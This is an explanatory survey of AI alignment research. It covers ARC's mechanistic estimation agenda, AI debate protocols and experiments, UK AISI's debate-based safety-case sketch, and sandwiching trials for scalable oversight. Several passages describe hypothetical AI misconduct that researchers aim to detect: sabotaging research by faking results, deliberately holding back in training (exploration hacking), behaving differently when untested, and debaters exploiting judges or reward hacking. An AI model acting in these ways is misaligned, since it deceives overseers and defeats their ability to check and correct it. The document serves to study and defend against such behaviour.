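After its search for an honest reporter, ARC turned to a question with a number for an answer. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a catastrophe detector C, perhaps a team of other AI models, which outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. If M is the model and D is a distribution of inputs x, the failure rate is

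$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[C(M(x))].$$

Developers would train M to make this number small, while a second process would adjust D toward dangerous situations to make it large. Both procedures require an estimate of the number, which ARC wants to calculate from the model's weights.

Suppose C outputs 1 exactly when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one failure by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

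The choice of D matters just as much. ARC's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. Testers can't produce those factors, and a randomly drawn input will practically never contain them. The model would therefore look safe even if testers had a perfect estimate of the average over ordinary inputs. ARC wants D to be flexible enough to include inputs that nobody can generate.

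### Heuristic estimation

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be a general method for estimates like the one above. Such a method would treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revise the estimate.

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each x is a random bit. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being all ones, so if we treat the pairs as independent, our first estimate of the chance that the circuit outputs 1 is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But x₂ appears in both pairs, and accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct. A *heuristic argument* of this kind isn't a proof, because another argument may change the estimate again.

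Exact answers are often impractical to compute, even for simple problems. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) considers the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. The exact formula adds up one term for every way of pairing the variables, so 20 variables require 654,729,075 terms.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

This method can succeed only if every large error in the simple estimate has a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

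Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turned this into a formal conjecture about *reversible circuits*, in which no two inputs give the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that reads C and an advice string π and accepts or rejects, such that:

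- for every C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no such π.

Meeting both conditions is hard, though an algorithm could meet just the first by always accepting, or just the second by always rejecting.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. In general it is

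$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is roughly that every circuit with property P has an explanation like this one that is short enough to check.

ARC reached this version after discarding simpler ones. In the first version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. V could check this fairly well without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs, so the conjecture would have been true for an uninteresting reason.

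Smaller coincidences can happen without a reason. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to describe and should come true 1% of the time. About a thousand possibilities are that short, so around ten of them should come true by chance.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that most specialists think is false. ARC's version is much weaker because V may sometimes be wrong. ARC also suspects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, since a circuit might have property P by chance. Researchers could still find a V that appears to work. If the conjecture turned out to be false for an important reason, ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks can be explained in this way and change direction.

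Others have begun to work on the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger versions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose neural networks as a setting for the conjecture.

### The matching sampling principle

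The conjecture says that explanations exist, but not how good an estimate they should give. In 2025 ARC chose sampling as the standard to meet. Let M be an architecture, such as a type of neural network, and θ its parameters. The network takes a context c and an input x, both random strings of bits. The *matching sampling principle* says that every architecture has an estimator G for which the following holds. For every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

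1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), about as long as running the network on 1/ε² samples.
2. On average over contexts, its squared error is no worse than sampling would give:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

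With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator has time for about 10,000 runs of the network and must be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples. The context is included because π could otherwise simply contain the network's average output. π is too short to list the answer for every possible context.

An explanation only helps if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that tracks the training and writes the explanation π as it goes, in a comparable amount of time. If explaining took exactly as long as training, developers would pay twice as much to train a model they could check.

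ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour is random. Suppose a network's average depends on 1,024 unrelated calculations and the estimator has time for 512. If it does those and treats the rest as evenly split, its estimate will be only slightly more accurate than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### Counting prime factors

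Michael Winer illustrates the third condition in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account of the programme written from his own point of view. Let λ(i) be +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(12) = −1, since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average

$$S=\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}}\lambda(i).$$

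Suppose two people each check the same m numbers. The first treats them as a sample and estimates S as the sum of the m results divided by m. The second assumes that λ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and that knowing one value doesn't help predict any other. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero to the second person's estimate, which is the same sum divided by 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

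The table uses invented results for m = 1,000. The last row replaces λ with a function that is always +1.

| Results of 1,000 checks | Sampling estimate | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 are +1 and 480 are −1 | 40/1,000 = 0.04 | 40/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004 |
| All 1,000 are +1 | 1 | 1,000/2³⁰ ≈ 0.0000009 |

If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, S should be about 0.00003 in size. A sampling estimate from 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times more, so the mechanistic estimate is far better. In the last row, the mechanistic estimate is far worse, because it stays near zero until somebody supplies the explanation that the function is always +1, while sampling gives the right answer immediately.

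Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero in the long run, but not that its values are unrelated. ARC is betting that if an assumption such as unrelatedness fails badly, there is an argument that explains the failure and that the estimator can use.

The same caution seems excessive for prime factors but reasonable for a model that might behave differently when nobody is testing it. A thousand safe answers don't by themselves give researchers a reason to expect the next one to be safe.

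### What researchers have established

The strongest result so far concerns *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) took MLPs with random weights and estimated each network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them.

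The inputs have a known distribution, so the researchers can calculate how the total reaching each neuron in the first layer varies. The neuron then replaces negative totals with zero. If its total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.40,$$

and nobody had to draw a sample to find that out. Later layers are harder, because their totals are no longer exactly Gaussian and the neurons are correlated. The method therefore passes a limited set of statistics, called *cumulants*, from layer to layer. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. In a wide network each total combines many neurons, which keeps these higher orders small.

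Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method can match sampling as the network gets wider. When the required error is small enough, a faster version beats sampling by a factor equal to the width. In experiments on networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for those with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

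They also tested rare events, by estimating how often a neuron's total would exceed 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples need, the method kept its relative error under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. It beat every alternative tested until the probability was close to one in 57 million. This is the most direct evidence that the approach could help with the original worry, but it comes from untrained networks, and the event tested was a neuron's total exceeding a threshold rather than catastrophic behaviour.

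When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suggest this may be because the guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes weights less random.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has other results of this kind, all for random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices, among others. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, describes earlier work in which methods that use a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did. The team then moved to simpler networks where it could develop the theory.

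In May 2026 ARC launched a public contest on the random-network problem with AIcrowd, with a $100,000 prize pool. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed limit on computation. The warm-up used networks with eight layers, a depth at which ARC's own methods perform poorly. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries close on 17 October 2026.

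### What is missing

Winer acknowledges that much of the plan doesn't exist yet, including a definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in any part of it. The rule allows random choices, as in the prime-factor example, provided they only decide what to examine. This is enough to guide research, but ordinary sampling already meets the principle's other two conditions, so nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until "mechanistic" is defined. The principle is bold, since, as Wu and colleagues point out, it would mean that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

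The next gap is in handling the structure a network learns during training. ARC's best guess is that an explanation of a network should resemble a compressed description of it. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle determine the whole network. But reconstructing the network from that short description means repeating the training, and ARC doesn't know how to turn the description into something an estimator can use quickly. Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands.

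Cryptography suggests that the structure may be impossible to recover from a finished network, because a program can probably be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC therefore wants to record the structure as it forms during training.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that this will work. According to *ARC's research agenda*, an essay by a mathematician, he objects that some of what a model learns is plain fact with no deeper reason behind it, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Winer expects new facts to go into the explanation as the model learns them. That may be right, but someone would still have to show how an algorithm can separate facts from structure in a network that has learned a lot of both.

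Researchers also need to know which inputs are realistic, and nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask chatbots for help with homework. Winer would learn this from samples. He argues that although training may have shaped the model to fool people, nothing has shaped its inputs to do so. In the same essay, he raises the objection that models now write much of what other models read. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, and Winer makes an exception for poisoned data.

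ARC also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, so that it has something to align the model to. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. He would like an AI system to defer to what its user will later judge to be good, without influencing that judgement, but he hasn't worked out how to express this mathematically.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to help when the catastrophe detector can be fooled. Researchers would first explain why C usually outputs 0 in training, then flag any input on which it outputs 0 for a different reason. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and a hacked camera would show one for another reason. If A(x) is 1 for a flagged input and 0 otherwise, developers would train the model to minimise

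$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big].$$

The formula is simple, but nobody can yet say what A means. Winer says no one has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. According to the essay, Matolcsi objects that a deceptive model might behave well for the same hidden reason throughout training, and that reason would then count as the usual one.

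### Is the recasting worth it?

Before 2025, ARC had no particular standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. Now the standard is whether a proposed estimator beats sampling, which people can check without agreeing about AI risk. Winer wants one specialist to work on the problem for transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, and another to work on it for abstract computing machines. The contest encourages entrants to use language models, which do well on problems with a clear score.

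Researchers could spend years improving that score without getting closer to resolving the original worry. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's announcement of the 2026 result, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would extend the method through each stage of training, and ARC expects it to be much harder. The base case alone gives no information about a trained chatbot. According to the essay, Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan succeeds at close to zero, and says ARC's researchers usually give it 10% to 20%.

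The plan could still be useful if anomaly detection never worked, because an estimator that worked on trained networks could reveal rare failures that a catastrophe detector would recognise. The effort is also small so far. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work on this approach full-time. Learned structure is probably the area to watch, since Winer says that good toy examples there would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag".

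## Debate between AI systems: using complexity theory and safety cases to divide the problem

ARC's plan needs a detector that recognises catastrophic answers. People can't do this if the system's knowledge far exceeds their own, because they can't check its work.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested using a second AI system to help a person check an AI system's answers. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the person decides which system said the most useful true things. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

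Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point. The debaters follow one line of argument, each choosing the reply that is hardest to answer, instead of listing everything in favour of each place. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two players is better at Go by watching one game and counting the score.

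The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this claim as something to test, but first asked how much a weak judge could learn if it were true.

### What a weak judge can settle

Researchers found an existing version of the question in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Theorists had also been studying contests between two opposing provers since 1981.

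Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H whose running time grows only polynomially with the question's length n, for example as n² rather than 2ⁿ. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The number of statements the judge receives then determines which questions it can settle.

| Statements | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions it can answer alone | P |
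| One | Questions where it can check Alice's answer | NP |
| Two | Whether Alice can make a claim that Bob can't refute | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Whether Alice can win a long exchange | PSPACE |

*PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Every question q in this class can be written as a debate:

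$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement x₀, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge ends up agreeing with her whatever Bob says.

Counting prime numbers shows how the judge can do so little work. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims there are seven. Bob disputes her total, so she has to say how many are in each half of the range, and he picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

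| Range | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 up to 7, and 3 from 8 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 up to 11, and 2 from 12 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 up to 13, and 1 from 14 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 at 14, and 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each row adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. A dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, would take only 100 rounds and still end with a single number to check. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have answered truthfully in every round, and Bob would have found no false count to challenge.

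Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The example also depends on Bob knowing which of Alice's counts is wrong, and in the large version he might have to do an enormous amount of counting to find out.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into claims so hard that the honest debater can't tell which one is false. This difficulty arose in trials with human debaters, and the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described it in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

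Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, the huge number from ARC's example, is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which nobody is known to have done. If he guesses wrong, he disputes a true claim and the judge sides with Alice.

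If she can keep dividing the question like this for six rounds, Bob has a one in a million chance of following the flaw through every round. The same could happen with a long research report. Bob may be certain that its conclusion is false, because it contradicts an experiment, but be unable to find the bad step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many. These debates avoid obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. This loses much of debate's appeal, which was that the judge could look at one small part of an argument that nobody had written out in full.

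### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short debates and changed Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward to the extent that he agrees with her.
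2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These imply a new probability for the claim they came from. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
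5. Alice picks one subclaim and the debate returns to step 2, with larger rewards than before.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was.

In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob gives a probability of zero that the number is prime. When Alice makes her claims about ten ranges, he replies that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but all ten can't be true, which is consistent with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. The claim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and another round would reduce the error to 0.01. Bob can therefore keep Alice's gain very small without finding a factor.

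But a dishonest Bob can use this tactic against a correct proof. If the proof has ten steps, he can claim that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 90% chance of being right. His estimates are again off by only 0.1 each, yet together they imply that the proof fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest argument to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true answer. The argument is ρ-stable if

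$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For the ten-step proof, ρ is 10. Suppose that 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies find this. To overturn the claim, Bob has to argue that 15 of the 60 are flawed, which means giving each of the 60 a 25% chance of being flawed. This makes ρ 4 for any number of studies split in the same proportion, and Alice can exploit errors that large.

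The main theorem covers debates with d levels of subclaims. An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For any other way of playing as Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η can be as small as the designers like if they give Bob enough computing power. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the extra amount doesn't depend on how hard the hidden flaw is to find. It does grow by a factor of 2^(3q) with the number q of subclaims in each round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each round can have only a few.

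Besides stability, the theorem requires that Alice can answer every subclaim her honest argument raises and that people judge the final claims correctly. Training also has to find the right strategies. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists by constructing him from the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Even if all of this holds, the guarantee covers only most questions.

To be safe, the method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it would reject many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

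An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Experiments with human and model judges

The first experiment on debate, by Irving and colleagues, used pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a judge program that saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The setup was favourable because the agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed.

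Experiments with debates in ordinary language gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debate didn't help people answer questions about a short story that they could read only briefly. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that it did help on questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to their longer debates and to their judges, who could ask questions but couldn't see the story at all. So some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, which is useful but different from helping a judge evaluate something too difficult to understand.

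In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this advantage by letting the judge see the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, another copy of it acted as a critic who was free to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the first model defended its answer without a critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises right and wrong answers.

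| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

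Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this as a rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The theory relies on a long exchange to let a weak judge settle hard questions, so these tasks may not have needed that part of debate.

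*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people acted as judges, choosing between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. In the main experiment, they chose once before and once after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

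Guessing would have given 50%. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so debate corrected some of those beliefs but left the judges only a little better than chance. A weighted vote of several people's answers did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the gain there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant.

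The effect of debate on weaker AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debates.

Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games between a weaker and a stronger model. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but all four did worse as the stronger model improved.

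These experiments mostly test whether debate helps a judge. Only a few have used debate to train the debaters, which was its original purpose. Carro and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2026. In one, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on feedback from an AI model. None of the experiments described here used prover-estimator debate.

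### Writing the safety argument before the evidence exists

Even a perfect debate protocol would be only part of an argument that an AI system is safe. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, writes *safety-case sketches* to work out what else is needed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a sketch, the researchers write the argument first and leave blanks where the evidence should be.

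*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The worry is that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. The developer has to defend four claims.

**Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.** Buhl and colleagues would support this with a proof that good strategies exist within realistic limits on computing power, and with evidence that the agent has stopped improving in training. But the agent might have stopped improving because it is deliberately holding back, and they don't know how to rule this out.

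**The game rewards correct answers.** Nobody can check the answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument to its end and asks a person about each one. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first claim. The second claim fails if people make systematic mistakes, or if a debater can use a word in different senses in different subclaims without anyone seeing both. The sketch leaves the evidence for stability blank.

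**The agent will behave similarly in use.** Developers would support this claim by continuing to hold debates about the agent's work and train it on the results, so that its training never ends.

**A few mistakes are tolerable.** Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 0.5% of them, about five, are bad. If effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent probably can't manage it before the reset. The developer has to show that a few mistakes are tolerable, which rules out any use where a single action could be disastrous.

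Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques. They use the gaps in the case to decide what to study, and the team's research agenda restates many of those gaps as questions for people in other fields.

| Gap in the argument | Restated problem | Who might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arguments may be unstable | Can an unstable computation be turned into a stable one that gives the same answers? | Complexity theorists |
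| People may judge badly | How should a debate put its final questions to people? | Cognitive scientists |
| The agent may hold back in training | If researchers train a model to hold back, can a method that doesn't know this detect it? | Machine learning researchers |
| The agent may choose harmful options among many acceptable ones | Can an algorithm force it to choose among them at random? | Theorists and machine learning researchers |

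Safety engineers have objected to how alignment researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that a safety case should help people find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but that alignment researchers tend to use one to justify a finished system. The debate sketch is partly an exception, because the team wrote it to guide research on systems that don't exist yet.

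### From holding back to bad contexts

The first claim shows how a gap becomes a research problem. Suppose a debater could raise a strong objection to a certain kind of computer code but withholds it to keep people from learning about the weakness. Researchers call this withholding *exploration hacking*. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so the debater never learns to use the objection. Its scores level off, just as they would if it had nothing left to learn.

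Buhl and colleagues ask whether the debater is giving up reward that it could have earned, because asking whether it is scheming would require a definition of scheming. One way to check is to look for a *bad context*, a situation in which the debater would answer differently, such as one where it does raise the objection. *Eliciting bad contexts* is the problem of finding such situations without already knowing what they are.

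UK AISI then restates this problem for singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies models such as neural networks, where many different settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour. The theory uses a measure called susceptibility to describe how a model would respond to a small change in its training data. The restated problem is to find what change in the data would produce a given change in behaviour. If a little extra data would greatly increase the debater's reward, the debater may have been holding back.

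A specialist could work on this without any interest in debate. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, also get a goal that doesn't require them to decode an entire network. But "a little" and "greatly" still need to be defined numerically. Extra data could also help a model that didn't know the objection, so a useful test would have to distinguish holding back from ignorance. UK AISI acknowledges that many problems on its list aren't yet concrete enough to work on.

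### Funding the separate problems

The team expected most people who could solve these problems to be working on something else, so it set out to fund them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund of the same name that launched in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time and advice from the team. The subjects include economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

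Governments, charities and AI companies pay for the fund. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and said its money would not influence which projects were chosen. The first grants went to projects in eight countries in February 2026. At the same time, DSIT, the government department responsible for UK AISI, promised a second round that summer in its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applications are now closed, and UK AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The fund has not announced results on its main page, but eight months is a short time for research of this kind.

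### Can anyone define systematic human error?

Dividing the problem works only if the pieces are smaller than the whole. One commenter on the team's agenda didn't expect debate to succeed but still thought many of the subproblems would be useful. However, the commenter doubted that all of them were small, and gave systematic human error as an example.

Random mistakes by judges matter little because they tend to cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones. To formalise this distinction, a researcher needs some account of when people make mistakes. The commenter asked, if the account is detailed enough, "what error isn't systematic?" A person may misjudge a claim because of its wording, because she is tired, or because she trusts the wrong expert. An account that covered every such cause would contain most of what makes alignment difficult. The commenter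 thought researchers would have to develop some notions gradually, or get them from other learned processes, instead of defining them first.

In reply, a member of the team proposed assuming only that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions. The debate protocol would then check whether errors on that fraction could have reversed the result, and report uncertainty if so. The team member conceded that this is still a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

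Suppose people are wrong about 1% of questions. If a debate depends on a single human judgement, that judgement could be one of the wrong ones, so the protocol should report uncertainty. If the answer depends on a majority of 90 judgements and 60 support it, 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to erase the majority, while a 1% error rate predicts about one error in 90. The answer looks reliable if the 90 questions are typical of the ones behind the 1% figure. But in a debate the prover helps choose the questions, and a dishonest prover would look for ones that people get wrong.

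## Supervising a stronger model: reducing a worry to one score

The worry that people won't be able to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves is hard to study. To measure how often human judges are wrong, researchers need to know the correct answers, and nobody can supply them if an AI system knows more than everyone else.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021. Researchers choose a task that an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, and the experts judge the results at the end. The method is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

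Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use Cotra's example of medical advice to explain how to test methods for supervising a stronger model. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with plenty of outdated research and uninformed posts. A group of people with no medical training may question the model or retrain it, but they can't ask a doctor or look anything up. If doctors later find that the group got sound advice from the model, the group's method might also work on questions that no doctor can answer.

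### A first trial with people

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read within the five-minute limit. The questions had known answers, so the researchers didn't need experts to mark the responses.

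| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts (exams) and readers without a time limit (story) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People got more out of the chatbot by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between, so they could compare its answers. But they also believed some plausible but false claims. When the group's vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

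Each task in the trial had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group who did far better than the others without the chatbot, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. The trial was also lenient because participants saw the correct answer after every question. This helped them discover which strategies worked, but people supervising a superhuman system would not have such feedback.

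### A small model in place of a person

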